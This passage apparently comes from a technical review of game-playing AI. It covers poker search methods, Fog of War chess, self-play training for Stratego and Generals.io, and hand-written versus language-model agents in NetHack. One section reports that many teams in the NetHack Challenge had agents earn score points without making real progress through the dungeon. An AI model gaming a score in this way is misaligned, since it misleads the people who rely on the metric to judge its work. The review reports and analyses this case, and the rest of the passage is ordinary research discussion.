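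Everyone hears the announcement and sees the action, so everyone can apply Bayes' rule. If a player announces that they would raise with an ace 90% of the time and with a two 10% of the time, a raise multiplies the odds of an ace over a two by nine. Both players therefore always agree on the probability of each card in each hand. These 104 probabilities, together with the public events of the game, form a public belief state.

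The version with the referee is strategically the same as the original if the players know each other's strategies. But it has no private information, so each public belief state has a fixed equilibrium value, like a position in Go. Kovařík, Seitz and colleagues (2019), in *Value Functions for Depth-Limited Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, prove that public information is the necessary and sufficient context for computing such values in two-player zero-sum games.

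ReBeL, a program that Brown and colleagues introduced at Facebook in 2020, uses these states for self-play. It runs CFR on the next part of the game, and a network supplies the values at the search limit. The results for the starting state become training data for the network. ReBeL then moves to one of the states at the limit and repeats this until the game ends. In a game without hidden information, this method is very similar to AlphaZero.

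During a real match, ReBeL doesn't know the opponent's strategy, so it stops CFR at a random round and assumes that both players follow the strategies from that round. A single search may produce the strategy "always rock", which is harmless as long as searches produce it 40% of the time and the opponent can't predict when. Brown and colleagues prove that, with an accurate value network, the resulting play is close to an equilibrium on average.

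DeepStack trained its networks on randomly generated beliefs, which Brown and colleagues compare to learning Go from randomly placed stones. To make this work, it needed hand-designed features and sampling rules. When Brown and colleagues trained a network on purely random beliefs in a simplified poker game, it learned nothing useful, while self-play worked well. ReBeL still used some poker knowledge, mainly a short list of sensible bet sizes.

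ReBeL beat Dong Kim, a leading specialist in the two-player game, by 165 ± 69 over 7,500 hands. The ±69 is one standard deviation, so a 95% interval runs from about 30 to 300. The result is good evidence that ReBeL was better than Kim, but not that it was better than Libratus, which had beaten a group of four professionals by 147.

Student of Games, whose final journal version appeared in 2023, extended the approach to chess, Go, poker and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives chase a mostly hidden fugitive. Its search starts with a small tree and adds the most relevant continuations while CFR is still running. It beat the strongest openly available program in two-player no-limit hold'em and the best previous program in Scotland Yard. Schmid and colleagues claim only strong performance in chess and Go. Their main achievement was using one algorithm for games with and without hidden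 information.

### Why poker is a small case

A Texas hold'em player has 52 × 51 ÷ 2 = 1,326 possible hands, so ReBeL's network receives two lists of 1,326 probabilities, one for each player. The input grows in proportion to the number of private situations each player could be in. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that this makes ReBeL impractical for Recon Chess, a form of chess where the players share very little knowledge.

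Zhang and Sandholm (2026), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, measure the difficulty in Fog of War chess. Players see only the squares their own pieces can move to, and they win by capturing the king. The rules involve no chance, but both sides' moves create hidden information.

Suppose both players have advanced all their pawns until they block each other, and then rearrange their other pieces behind them. Each side has about 2 billion possible arrangements. A player knows their own arrangement but not the opponent's, so the information set contains about 2 billion positions. Neither arrangement is public, so a search based on public beliefs must allow for every combination of the two, about 4 × 10¹⁸ positions. These positions form the common-knowledge set, the smallest set for which both players know that it contains the true position,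 both know that they both know this, and so on indefinitely. In two-player hold'em, this set has at most about 1.6 million members.

Even positions that seem unrelated can belong to the same set. Zhang and Sandholm give two positions, each reached after two moves per side, that are connected by nine levels of reasoning about what one player thinks the other might think.

### Obscuro

Zhang and Sandholm's program Obscuro plays Fog of War chess without ever computing the common-knowledge set. On each turn it does the following:

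1. It updates a complete list of the positions that fit its own observations, and draws a few hundred at random. The list has about 17,000 positions on average and rarely more than a million.
2. It adds these positions to the search tree from its previous turn and discards positions that matter only for high-order knowledge.
3. A fast version of CFR computes approximate equilibrium strategies for this tree.
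4. Meanwhile, the program extends the tree where those strategies lead. Stockfish 14, an engine for ordinary chess, scores the new positions as if both players could see everything.
5. When time runs out, Obscuro chooses one of at most three moves, using the computed probabilities.

The discarding step keeps every sampled position that could be the real one, and every position the opponent might think is real if the game were in one of those. It drops a position if Obscuro can deduce that the opponent knows Obscuro has ruled it out.

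To bluff, Obscuro has to keep positions in its search that it can already rule out. In one game, playing White, it captured a piece with a bishop that was left undefended. Black's queen could have taken the bishop, but Black couldn't see White's queen, which might have been defending it and could then have recaptured. Obscuro could rule out that position, but had to include it in the search to find that the bluff would work. Searches that treat the opponent as seeing the whole board cannot find such moves.

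Obscuro scored 85.1% over 1,000 games against the previous best program, with 834 wins, 33 draws and 133 losses. It then played 117 fast games against people of varying strength. The researchers excluded 17 for reasons such as lost connections or opponents deliberately losing, and Obscuro won 97 of the remaining 100.

Finally, Obscuro beat the top-ranked player on chess.com's Fog of War list by 16 games to 4. The match lasted two days, so the player could study the first ten games overnight. The 95% interval for Obscuro's winning rate is about 56% to 94%. This supports the claim that Obscuro was the stronger player, but the margin is uncertain, and all the games were fast, as is usual in Fog of War chess.

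To find out which techniques mattered, the researchers had Obscuro play versions of itself that lacked one of them:

| Change to the opponent | Obscuro's score |
|---|---|
| Simple hand-written evaluation instead of Stockfish | 81.9% |
| No limit on how much it randomises | 70.2% |
| Part of its own strategy fixed from the previous turn | 58.0% |
| Earlier method of extending the tree | 53.3% |
| Opponent's possible situations all weighted equally | 53.3% |

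Less randomness helps even though the game requires mixed strategies, because CFR's probabilities fluctuate during a short search and some of the moves it mixes in are mistakes. Removing all randomness would be worse, since an opponent who could predict every move would effectively be playing ordinary chess.

Stockfish's evaluation uses a neural network that had not been trained for Fog of War. The program was much weaker with a hand-written replacement that counts only the pieces and the squares each side can see, but it still scored 55.0% over 10,000 games against the previous best program. Both the evaluation and the search therefore made a large difference.

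Stockfish also gives each position a single value, which is the flaw in the rock-paper-scissors search. This probably matters less in Obscuro because its tree reaches nearly 11 moves ahead on average, counting both sides' moves, and CFR accounts for hidden information within the tree. Zhang and Sandholm suggest adding a choice of opponent strategies at the depth limit, as in Pluribus, or training a network for the game itself.

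Obscuro played its human opponents on one desktop computer with a six-core processor, whereas ReBeL used up to 128 machines with eight graphics processors each to generate training data. But Obscuro uses an evaluation from a closely related game and must keep every possible position in memory. In many larger games, no such evaluation is available and the possible positions would not fit in memory.

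### Training during play

*Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, August 2026) proposes a way to search without listing the possible positions. The program starts with a policy network trained by self-play. At each decision, it trains that network for a few more seconds on games that begin from the current situation. It restores the original weights after the match because early tests suggested that improvements for one situation made play worse in others.

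A separate transformer generates plausible starting positions for the extra games by predicting sequences of actions, including hidden ones, that would explain what the player has seen. It keeps training during play because a change in strategy changes which positions are likely.

The researchers compared two safeguards against unsafe search. One is DeepStack's imaginary choice for the opponent, with a small temporary network making the choice. The other penalises the policy for moving away from the original. If the original strategy has exploitability ε, the penalty has strength η and the largest possible reward is R, then retraining on a whole game leaves an exploitability of at most

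ε + R√(4ε/η)

The bound is loose, at about 0.46 when ε = 0.01, R = 1 and η is 0.2, the value used in the experiments. The bound also doesn't cover a whole game when the program retrains separately for individual situations.

In Battleship, a policy retrained during play won more than 80% of games against the original policy, which had been given the same amount of extra time for ordinary training from the start of the game. Retraining also brought larger gains than the single-step search used by Ataraxos, a superhuman Stratego program. The tests used Battleship and the card game Goofspiel, so they don't show that retraining would beat Ataraxos at Stratego.

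In versions of these games small enough to measure exploitability, and in a simplified form of poker, retraining made weak strategies much harder to exploit. But with the imaginary choice as a safeguard, the strongest starting strategies in Goofspiel and the poker game became slightly easier to exploit. Kubicek and colleagues suspect that the searches were too short and that errors in the estimated values and generated positions added noise.

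## How far has self-play training got in games with hidden information?

By 2026, self-play had produced programs that beat the strongest human players at Stratego and at Generals.io, a real-time strategy game in which fog hides most of the map. These programs were trained more simply than earlier ones for hidden-information games. Hidden information does cause a real problem for ordinary self-play, and for years many researchers had believed that it made the method unworkable.

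### Why self-play can go in circles

In matching pennies, two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails. The first player wins a point if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. In equilibrium, both play heads half the time. Suppose two networks learn the game by self-play and the first favours heads. The second earns more with tails, so it shifts towards tails. The first then does better with tails too, the second moves back to heads, and the cycle continues. Each change improves a network's results against its current opponent, but the networks get no closer to the equilibrium.

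In Go, the best move stays best even if the opponent expects it, but in games with hidden information, an opponent can often exploit a predictable player. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that naive self-play can then end with a policy that is as exploitable as possible. Some methods, such as DQN, choose the action with the highest estimated value, so they can't represent a policy that chooses between two actions with equal probability. Policy-gradient methods can, because their network outputs a probability for each action, and training makes successful actions more likely. But in self-play these probabilities tend to circle the equilibrium, drift away from it or change chaotically.

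CFR, the poker method, handles such cycles by averaging its strategies, which is easy when they are stored in a table. But averaging the weights of two networks does not average their strategies, so a program has to store all the old networks or train another network to imitate their average. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) note in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that storing the networks takes a lot of memory and imitating their average introduces errors.

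Other methods train each new network against its predecessors, so that it doesn't lose the ability to beat old strategies. The opponent is the average of all earlier policies in fictitious play, and an equilibrium mixture of them in the double oracle method. Both methods eventually approach an equilibrium, but they may need a great many policies, each of which requires a complete round of reinforcement learning.

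### Damping the cycle

Regularisation changes the reward so that a player loses something by moving away from a reference policy. In the version that Perolat and colleagues use, a player who takes action a while the opponent takes action b receives

r − η ln[π(a) ÷ π_ref(a)] + η ln[π′(b) ÷ π′_ref(b)]

Here r is the ordinary reward, π is the player's policy and π′ is the opponent's. An action earns less if the player chooses it more often than the reference policy would. With a 50-50 reference and η = 0.2, a player who chooses heads 90% of the time loses about 0.07 points a game on average. The opponent gains whatever the player loses, so the game is still zero-sum.

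This small penalty works like friction on a pendulum. The modified game has a single resting point, and the policy's distance from it shrinks exponentially. The resting point isn't yet the equilibrium of the original game because the reference policy shifts it, so the algorithm, R-NaD, makes that point the new reference policy and starts again.

In Perolat and colleagues' matching pennies example, both reference policies start at 99.9% heads. At the first resting point, the first player chooses heads 89.6% of the time and the second 26.3%. Continuing the calculation gives 47% and 39% at the next resting point, then 48% and 50% at the one after. A larger η makes each round settle faster but leaves the resting point closer to the old reference, so more rounds may be needed.

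Magnetic mirror descent, or MMD, is a simpler relative. At every step, it chooses the policy π that maximises

Σ π(a) q(a) − α KL(π, ρ) − β KL(π, π_old)

The first term is the expected value of the player's action. KL measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The α term pulls the policy towards a reference ρ, such as choosing at random, and the β term limits how far the policy can move in one step.

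Researchers have begun to prove guarantees for these methods. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) gives the first proof that a policy-gradient method in self-play can reach a regularised equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information. "Best-iterate" means the guarantee covers the best policy found during training, which may not be the last one.

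### Dota 2, StarCraft II and Stratego, 2019 to 2022

The first successes in large games needed a lot of computing and extra help. OpenAI Five learned Dota 2, in which two teams of five heroes fight over a map and each team sees only the area near its own units and buildings. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI Five beat the world champions, Team OG, 2–0 in April 2019, then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. Excluding the 3,140 games that people abandoned, it won 99.0%.

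OpenAI Five trained for ten months and used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computing (one petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ calculations per second for a day). It played 80% of its training games against its current version and 20% against older ones. Its designers also rewarded intermediate successes such as collecting resources, and Berner and colleagues describe these rewards as important for training. Hand-written scripts chose which items to buy, and the program could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes.

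AlphaStar reached grandmaster level in StarCraft II in the same year. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes its training as a combination of imitating human games, self-play and "league" training, in which several agents trained at once against a changing mixture of all the policies so far.

DeepMind's DeepNash (2022) learned Stratego, a game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, without using human games or a pool of old opponents. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 starting hands in Texas hold'em, so the search methods that had worked in poker were impractical. DeepNash trained with Regularised Nash Dynamics (R-NaD) and chose its moves without search.

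DeepNash learned to bluff in Stratego. In one game, it chased a strong enemy piece with a weak, unidentified one, as if the weak piece were the strongest on the board. The opponent sent its Spy, the only piece that can capture the strongest one by attacking it, and lost the Spy. DeepNash also made occasional absurd moves, because its network gave every legal move a probability above zero. Its developers reduced these with further training that removed very unlikely moves, and filtered out the remaining obvious mistakes during play.

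DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the Gravon website in April 2022, which put it third in the site's rankings. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) argue that this record overstates DeepNash's strength. Most strong players had left Gravon by then, and the opponents didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy. Sokota and colleagues built a rival program, but DeepNash's results at the 2023 world championship support their argument. It won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and the losses included games against most of the highest-ranked players it met. Sokota and colleagues estimate that training DeepNash would have cost $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices, based partly on a developer's recollection of how long it took.

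### Were the specialised methods necessary?

OpenAI Five had learned with PPO, a general-purpose policy-gradient method. PPO limits how far each update can move the policy and usually adds a bonus for entropy, which measures how random the policy is, so its main components are much the same as MMD's. In studies of games with hidden information, however, PPO had mostly appeared as a weak baseline. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that other researchers had tuned it badly, especially by using the small entropy bonus that suits single-agent tasks.

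To test this fairly, they needed to know how exploitable each policy was, so they wrote fast code to calculate exact exploitability in five games, each with about 6 to 27 million information sets. One was a version of Liar's Dice, and the other four were versions of tic-tac-toe and 3 × 3 Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. Matches between programs are a poor substitute for this calculation, because A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A.

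The researchers compared seven algorithms: PPO, its variant PPG, MMD, R-NaD, and one algorithm each based on fictitious play, double oracle and CFR. For every algorithm and game, they tried 50 combinations of settings three times each, then ran the best five combinations another ten times, for a total of 7,000 training runs.

The three general policy-gradient methods did best and were roughly equal. R-NaD and the algorithm based on fictitious play matched or nearly matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. The double oracle algorithm was mostly uncompetitive, and the CFR algorithm was uncompetitive in every game.

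This is strong evidence that researchers had dismissed PPO too easily, but weaker evidence against the specialised methods as a whole. Rudolph and colleagues tested the original versions of the fictitious-play and double-oracle algorithms, which have dozens of variants, and four of their five games are very similar. They also stopped every run after 10 million steps, although preliminary tests suggested that all the algorithms were still improving at that point. Samuel Sokota, one of the researchers, had helped to develop MMD, but the team published all its runs and code so that others can check the tuning.

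### How Ataraxos plays Stratego

Sokota and several of the same colleagues then applied these ideas to full-size Stratego. Their program Ataraxos, which they described in *Nature* in 2026, works as follows:

1. A setup network places the 40 pieces one at a time, and a separate move network chooses moves and estimates who will win. Both start from random weights and learn only from self-play.
2. Early in training, regularisation is strong and the updates are large. Both become weaker as training goes on. The reference policy for moves picks a movable piece at random and then a random legal move for it.
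3. After self-play ends, a belief network learns to guess the opponent's hidden pieces from everything the player has seen. The self-play games provide the correct answers.
4. During a match, the belief network generates many plausible arrangements of the hidden pieces. For each candidate move, the program plays on from these arrangements for up to 40 moves, with the move network choosing for both sides, and averages the estimated values of the positions it reaches.
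5. The program uses these averages for one more MMD update, which affects only the current decision, and draws its move from the resulting probabilities.

The schedule in step 2 matters because regularisation that is too weak lets the policy lose its randomness. When Sokota and colleagues reduced regularisation too quickly, the program improved fast at first, then stopped learning and often became easy to exploit. Reducing it too slowly kept the program weak. Large updates are safe only while regularisation is strong enough to damp the cycles they would otherwise cause.

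Ataraxos also trains only on moves that turned out much better or worse than expected. This made each round of training about 2.5 times faster. To the researchers' surprise, the program also learned more from the same number of games.

The search in steps 4 and 5 avoids the enormous sets of positions that ReBeL and Obscuro would have to handle in Stratego. It never lists the possible arrangements, and it doesn't calculate a new equilibrium. It does assume that the opponent plays like the move network, which is the kind of assumption that makes search unsafe. The protection comes from the same penalties as in training. The MMD update has a simple solution:

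π_new(a) ∝ [π_old(a)^β × ρ(a)^α × e^q(a)]^(1/(α + β))

Ataraxos used β = 0.02 and α = 0.002. Suppose the network and the reference policy each give two moves equal probability, and the search estimates one move's value as 0.02 higher on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The update then makes that move about 2.5 times as likely as the other. With β = 0, it would become about 22,000 times as likely, so a tiny error in the estimates could determine which move is played.

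The researchers measured several versions in Elo points, a rating scale on which a lead of 100 points corresponds to an expected score of about 64%:

| Version of Ataraxos | Elo |
|---|---|
| Full search | 2,218 |
| Search without the pull towards the random policy (α = 0) | 2,174 |
| Search with beliefs that assume the opponent moved at random | 2,148 |
| No search | 2,095 |
| Search without the penalty for leaving the trained policy (β = 0) | 1,733 |

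Unrestrained search was therefore far worse than no search. The table also shows that most of the playing strength comes from the trained network. Sokota and colleagues acknowledge that imitating a single training update limits how much a search can add, however long it runs.

### Ataraxos against people and other programs

Ataraxos played 20 games of Stratego against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. It won 15, lost one and drew four. The games took place over three weeks, so Niemeijer had time to look for weaknesses, and he knew that the program would not adapt to him. He received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Players at the 2025 world championship then played 40 games against Ataraxos and won two.

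The result at the world championship makes it unlikely that luck or the opponent's unsuitable style explains the outcome of the twenty-game series. Twenty games against one person would normally leave some doubt, especially in a game with so much bluffing.

Training used 16 graphics processors for a week and four more for four days, which would cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices. The researchers estimate that the self-play run cost about 1/500 as much as DeepNash's and used 1/30 as many games. The two programs never played each other, because DeepMind told the researchers that DeepNash's code no longer works.

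The same design worked in three other games. In Barrage Stratego, where each player has eight pieces, the move network without search beat three of the world's top four players, each in a 50-game series. The closest series was against Niemeijer, who lost 26 games, won 21 and drew three. With search, Ataraxos won a second series against him by 31 to 14, with five draws, even though he now knew its style.

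Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints. Ataraxos set new records with two, three, four and five players. With three players, it averaged 24.86 out of 25 and got a perfect score in 90% of games. Ataraxos also beat the two leading programs, PerfectDou and DouZero, at *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game where one player faces a team of two. These results are interesting because the equilibrium guarantee for two-player zero-sum games doesn't apply to either game. But they only compare Ataraxos with other programs, so they don't show how it would do against human experts or with human partners.

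### Generals.io

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) presents a trained program that, unlike Ataraxos, doesn't search during play. In Generals.io, two players spread their armies over a grid of up to 23 × 23 squares, and each tries to capture the other's base, called the general. Each player sees only the squares they own and the adjacent ones, but a public scoreboard shows each side's total land and soldiers. Both players move at the same time, every half second.

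The program is a transformer with about 15 million weights. It trained with PPO and an entropy bonus, playing only against the current version of itself, and received a reward only for winning or losing. Because a random policy almost never finds a distant base, the first training games placed the two bases 2 to 6 steps apart. The distance then grew in stages to the normal 17 steps or more. Training took seven days on four graphics processors.

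Straka and colleagues also kept a running average of the network's weights and used the averaged network in real games. From 4,000 training rounds onwards, it was stronger than the latest network in every comparison, by 65 Elo points on average. They suspect that the averaged network can still handle opponents that the latest version no longer meets.

The program played on the game's public server for two months in 2026 and came first in all ten weekly rankings. It won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games. Counting some games played after that period, it beat Mithraaaa, whom the community considers the best player ever, by 189 to 67, and shimatetsu, the other top human, by 32 to 18. The result against Mithraaaa is very clear, but the one against shimatetsu is less so, since the lower 95% bound on the program's winning rate is only 51%. The program also never misses a half-second turn, which gives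 it an advantage over people that is unrelated to hidden information.

Comparisons with other programs avoid that problem. The strongest hand-written one, Human.exe, goes through about thirty plans in a fixed order every turn and carries out the first that applies. It uses established algorithms for gathering armies, expanding and intercepting attacks. It also tracks where armies that disappeared into the fog might be, and estimates the enemy base's location from changes in the scoreboard. The new program won all 13 games against it.

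An earlier network, zero v3, had won only 54.8% of 529 games against Human.exe, so self-play training doesn't guarantee that a network will outperform good hand-written rules. Zero v3 had more help in training than the new program: it began by imitating expert players, received shaped rewards, and trained in a population of three models. The new program still beat zero v3 in 22 of 23 games and lost the other because of a connection failure.

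The two networks differed in several ways, including architecture, simulator and amount of training, so the results don't prove that the earlier aids were harmful. One experiment suggests that shaped rewards, given here for gaining land and soldiers, were useful when computing power was scarce. Straka and colleagues trained smaller networks with and without these rewards. After 24 hours, the networks with them were 150 Elo points stronger on average, but after 48 hours their lead had fallen to about 90 points. The final program trained on roughly ten times as many game turns, which may have made the extra rewards unnecessary.

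### Tracking an unseen base

Good play in Generals.io requires some idea of where the enemy base is. The transformer divides the map into blocks of 3 × 3 squares and has 56 attention heads, each of which calculates how much weight to give to every block. Straka and colleagues found one head whose attention seemed to follow the likely position of the base. They checked it in 2,048 self-play games by comparing the block with the most weight to the real location:

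| Stage of the game | Correct block | Correct or neighbouring block |
|---|---|---|
| Before meeting the enemy | 3% | 23% |
| After meeting the enemy, base still unseen | 32% | 79% |
| After seeing the base | 94% | 99% |
| Random guess, for comparison | 1.6% | 12% |

In one game, the attention narrowed to a single region while the program saw no enemies, possibly because an opponent who had started nearby would already have attacked. Nobody had trained the head to find the base, so this looks like a belief that developed because it helped the program win. But the researchers chose this head because it matched best, and they didn't test whether changing its attention would change the program's moves.

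### Simulators, chance and memory

Ataraxos and the Generals.io program both depend on very fast, exact simulators. Ataraxos trained on 208 billion game steps in its main run. The Generals.io simulator can process more than 40 million turns per second on one graphics processor, and it reproduced all 10,000 recorded games that Straka and colleagues tested it on. Sokota and colleagues limit their claim to problems for which someone can build a fast, accurate simulator.

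Stratego and Generals.io don't test how well a program handles randomness during play. Stratego involves no chance, and in Generals.io only the map and starting positions are random. After that, the two players' moves determine what happens. A memorised list of actions still wouldn't work in Generals.io, because the map changes from game to game and the opponent reacts. Shuffled cards add some chance to Hanabi and *dou dizhu*, but the simulator has the exact odds.

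People also decided much of what the two programs remember. The Generals.io network receives a map of every square it has seen, the size of the enemy army last seen on each square, and how long ago that was. It also receives the opponent's land and army totals for the last 512 turns. Ataraxos receives the last 32 moves, along with records of which pieces have threatened, avoided or protected others and how captured pieces were lost. OpenAI Five had a recurrent memory, an LSTM with 4,096 units, but training traced errors back through only 16 steps, or about two seconds of play. Sokota and colleagues tried networks that learn directly from the sequence of past positions. These predicted hidden pieces much more accurately for the same amount of computing, but they didn't bring a similar gain in self-play, where they took too much time and memory.

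## How do hand-written programs, trained networks and language models compare in NetHack and similar games?

Trained networks eventually overtook hand-written programs in most of the games covered so far, but not in NetHack. A hand-written program called AutoAscend won a 2021 competition well ahead of every network, and none of the language-model agents described below has clearly matched its average score. The agent that comes closest writes and revises its own rules, which makes the distinction between networks and hand-written programs less clear.

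### What makes NetHack difficult

A NetHack player explores more than 50 dungeon levels to find the Amulet of Yendor and bring it back to the surface. The game generates a new dungeon every time, and the map appears only as the player explores. Chance also affects fights and what the player finds. The player needs a good memory and a lot of patience but, unlike in poker or Stratego, doesn't need to bluff or use mixed strategies, because no opponent studies the player's habits.

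Death in NetHack is permanent. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) note that successful games last tens to hundreds of thousands of turns and that a single mistake can end a game. If a player has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a fatal mistake on each turn, the chance of surviving 50,000 turns is 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

Agents almost never win, so they would learn nothing from a reward for winning. Researchers instead mostly use the game's score, which goes up when the player reaches deeper levels, kills monsters or collects gold.

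### The 2021 NetHack Challenge

The NetHack Challenge, a competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, was open to both hand-written programs and trained networks, and ranked them mainly by median score. *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (2022) reports that the hand-written programs had three times the median score of the networks trained by reinforcement learning, even though the networks improved fivefold during the competition.

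*Dungeons and Data* (2022) gives AutoAscend a median score of 5,422 and a mean of 10,105. AutoAscend's median was almost 3 times that of the best network and its mean nearly 5 times, which would put the network's median a little above 1,800 and its mean a little above 2,000.

Human scores vary far more. In the same collection of games, the median human score was 836 but the mean was 127,218, because a few very successful games pull up the average. AutoAscend's median would place it in the top 7% of all players. Among players who had ever scored more than 2,000, and so no longer counted as beginners, it would be in the top 15% by median but only the top 33% by mean. It plays consistently well by the standards of casual players but never comes near winning. A typical winning game scores several orders of magnitude more than the best programs' median.

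An older hand-written program, BotHack, won an earlier version of NetHack, but *LuckyMera* (2023) explains that it relied mostly on an exploit that no longer works.

AutoAscend's advantage probably comes partly from its developers' knowledge of the game. They could write down which food is safe to eat, whereas a network that learns from the score has to eat something poisonous, lose the game and work out that the meal caused the loss. Consistent with this, the organisers recommend that future competitions encourage entrants to use the NetHack wiki, the game's source code and recordings of human games. The result is only weak evidence that rules handle chance or hidden maps better than networks do, because the two sides didn't start with the same information.

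### How AutoAscend plays

AutoAscend uses no neural network. On each turn, it reads the screen and updates its record of the game, which includes important facts that may no longer be visible. It then checks a list of strategies in order of priority. Each strategy has conditions for when it applies, and a central controller switches between strategies as those conditions change. Human.exe, the hand-written Generals.io program, works in much the same way.

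AutoAscend has strategies for fighting, choosing food, exploring, and collecting and identifying items. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (2023) describes how these strategies share simpler routines for smaller goals. Some are highly specialised. *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024) notes that AutoAscend has a solver for Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle that appears in the dungeon, and that it dips a long sword into fountains to try to get the sword Excalibur.

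Its overall plan is cautious. The character stays on the first dungeon level until it reaches experience level 8, then goes down quickly. The results depend heavily on the type of character and are best with the Valkyrie, a strong fighter.

AutoAscend has also been used to produce training data for networks. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* adds code that records which strategy produced each action, and uses the modified program to create a dataset called HiHack. The strategy labels add information because a step east could be part of a fight, a search for food or a walk to the stairs, and a network trained only on the actions has to infer which. Cupiał and colleagues summarise the result as showing that this kind of hierarchy, in which a high-level choice governs many small actions, helps networks learn NetHack by imitation.

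### A different measure of progress

The NetHack Challenge also showed that the score is a flawed measure, because many teams found ways to earn points without making progress through the dungeon. BALROG, a set of six game environments for testing language models, therefore uses a different measure for NetHack. According to Epoch AI's *BALROG*, this measure depends on the deepest dungeon level and the highest experience level that the agent reaches. Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *PRO-LONG* that the measure converts these levels into the probability that a human player who had got that far would go on to win.

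A person who reaches level 11 has usually built up a strong character on the way, but an agent can dig straight down and arrive with a weak one, so a result of 20% doesn't mean that the agent has a 20% chance of winning. Progress on BALROG can also differ sharply from the score. Digging raises progress but hurts the score, because a weak character soon dies.

In BALROG's standard setup, a language model receives the last 16 observations and has no tools. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, played five games of NetHack, and its best reached 20.61%, the highest of any game on the public leaderboard.

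### Hand-written skills for language models

Most language-model agents choose every step, which is slow and gives them many chances to make mistakes. Cupiał and colleagues built CodeHack, a library of 78 hand-written skills such as "explore" and "pick up armour". Each skill is a short program that carries out many small actions. It returns control to the language model when it finishes or when something unexpected happens, such as the character losing health.

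They tested 14 language models without further training. The models could use only basic commands, only skills, or both:

| Average over 14 models | Basic commands | Both | Skills only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BALROG progress | 0.69% | 1.88% | 1.98% |
| Score | 84 | 291 | 318 |
| Deepest dungeon level | 1.2 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Price per game | $4.35 | $1.36 | $0.59 |

Skills nearly tripled progress and cut the price by 86%, since the model made far fewer decisions. GPT-5, the strongest of the 14 models, reached the fourth dungeon level in 84% of games with skills and in 3% without them. But even with skills, the models averaged a score of only 318, and AutoAscend's median is about 17 times that.

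Basic commands are useful when no skill in the library fits the situation. In one game, GPT-5 was trapped in a vault where a guard wanted it to drop its gold. After several failed attempts with its skills, the model dropped the gold with a basic command, walked out and went back to using skills. Cupiał and colleagues also tested removing one group of skills at a time, and performance generally fell less for agents that could fall back on basic commands.

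Skills also helped networks learn. Cupiał and colleagues trained two small language models with PPO, a reinforcement learning method. One of them, Qwen-3.5-4B, improved its average depth from 1.2 to 1.5 levels with basic commands and from 2.5 to 5.5 with skills. Every agent had the same number of training updates and decisions. One skill can cover many game steps, so the agents with skills may have seen more of the game. But they also learned faster in elapsed time, so counting decisions instead of game steps is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

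### A searchable record of everything

Many language-model agents keep notes during a long game, but the notes can leave out details that seem unimportant at first and matter thousands of turns later. In PRO-LONG, the software logs every observation and action. The agent searches this log by text or with small Python programs it writes, so the model reads only the parts it looks up.

Fox and colleagues had agents play five NetHack games in a row, keeping their log from one game to the next, and averaged the best BALROG result from each series. With GPT-5.6, the average was 24.5% with the log and 13.5% for an otherwise similar agent without it. With Kimi K3, a weaker model, the averages were 11.3% and 5.1%. Agents with and without the log performed about equally well in the first game, when the log contained nothing from earlier games.

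Taking the best of five games raises an agent's result even if it learns nothing, because it has five chances to be lucky. This applies equally to agents with and without the log, so it doesn't explain the gap between them, but it makes the 24.5% hard to compare with results from single games. PRO-LONG's best first game reached 25.7%, above the leaderboard's 20.61%, though the 25.7% is the best of ten first games with one model and the 20.61% is the best of five with another.

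All five games in a series also used the same seed, the number that starts the game's random-number generator, so parts of the dungeon may have been the same each time. If so, the log could help by recording where things were as well as general lessons, but only the lessons would be useful in a new dungeon.

### Memory without chance in ARC-AGI-3

Fox and colleagues also tested PRO-LONG on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games with undisclosed rules. The agent sees the whole 64 × 64 board but has to work out what its actions do and what the goal is. In some games, what happens next depends on past moves as well as the current board. In one, for example, the player can "rewind" to create a ghost that repeats the player's earlier path.

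The ARC-AGI-3 games show little sign of chance. Agents write Python simulators of them, check the predictions against the log, and plan routes of more than 50 moves. In one game, PRO-LONG scored perfectly this way in all five attempts, which would be very unlikely if the pieces moved at random. ARC-AGI-3 therefore tests how well agents discover rules and remember the past, and is of little use for measuring how they handle randomness.

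Scores on ARC-AGI-3, as a test of memory, can depend heavily on the software around a model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, describes tests from September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that keeps the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. A low score for a language-model agent can therefore reflect poor memory management rather than the limits of the model.

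### Agents that write their own controllers

CodeHack's skills came from people. Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Plasticity*, studied whether agents can write such programs themselves and improve them with experience. The language model's weights never change, and everything it learns has to go into files. The process in NetHack works as follows:

1. The agent plays ten new games as a Valkyrie, with an expert guide to NetHack and whatever files it has inherited.
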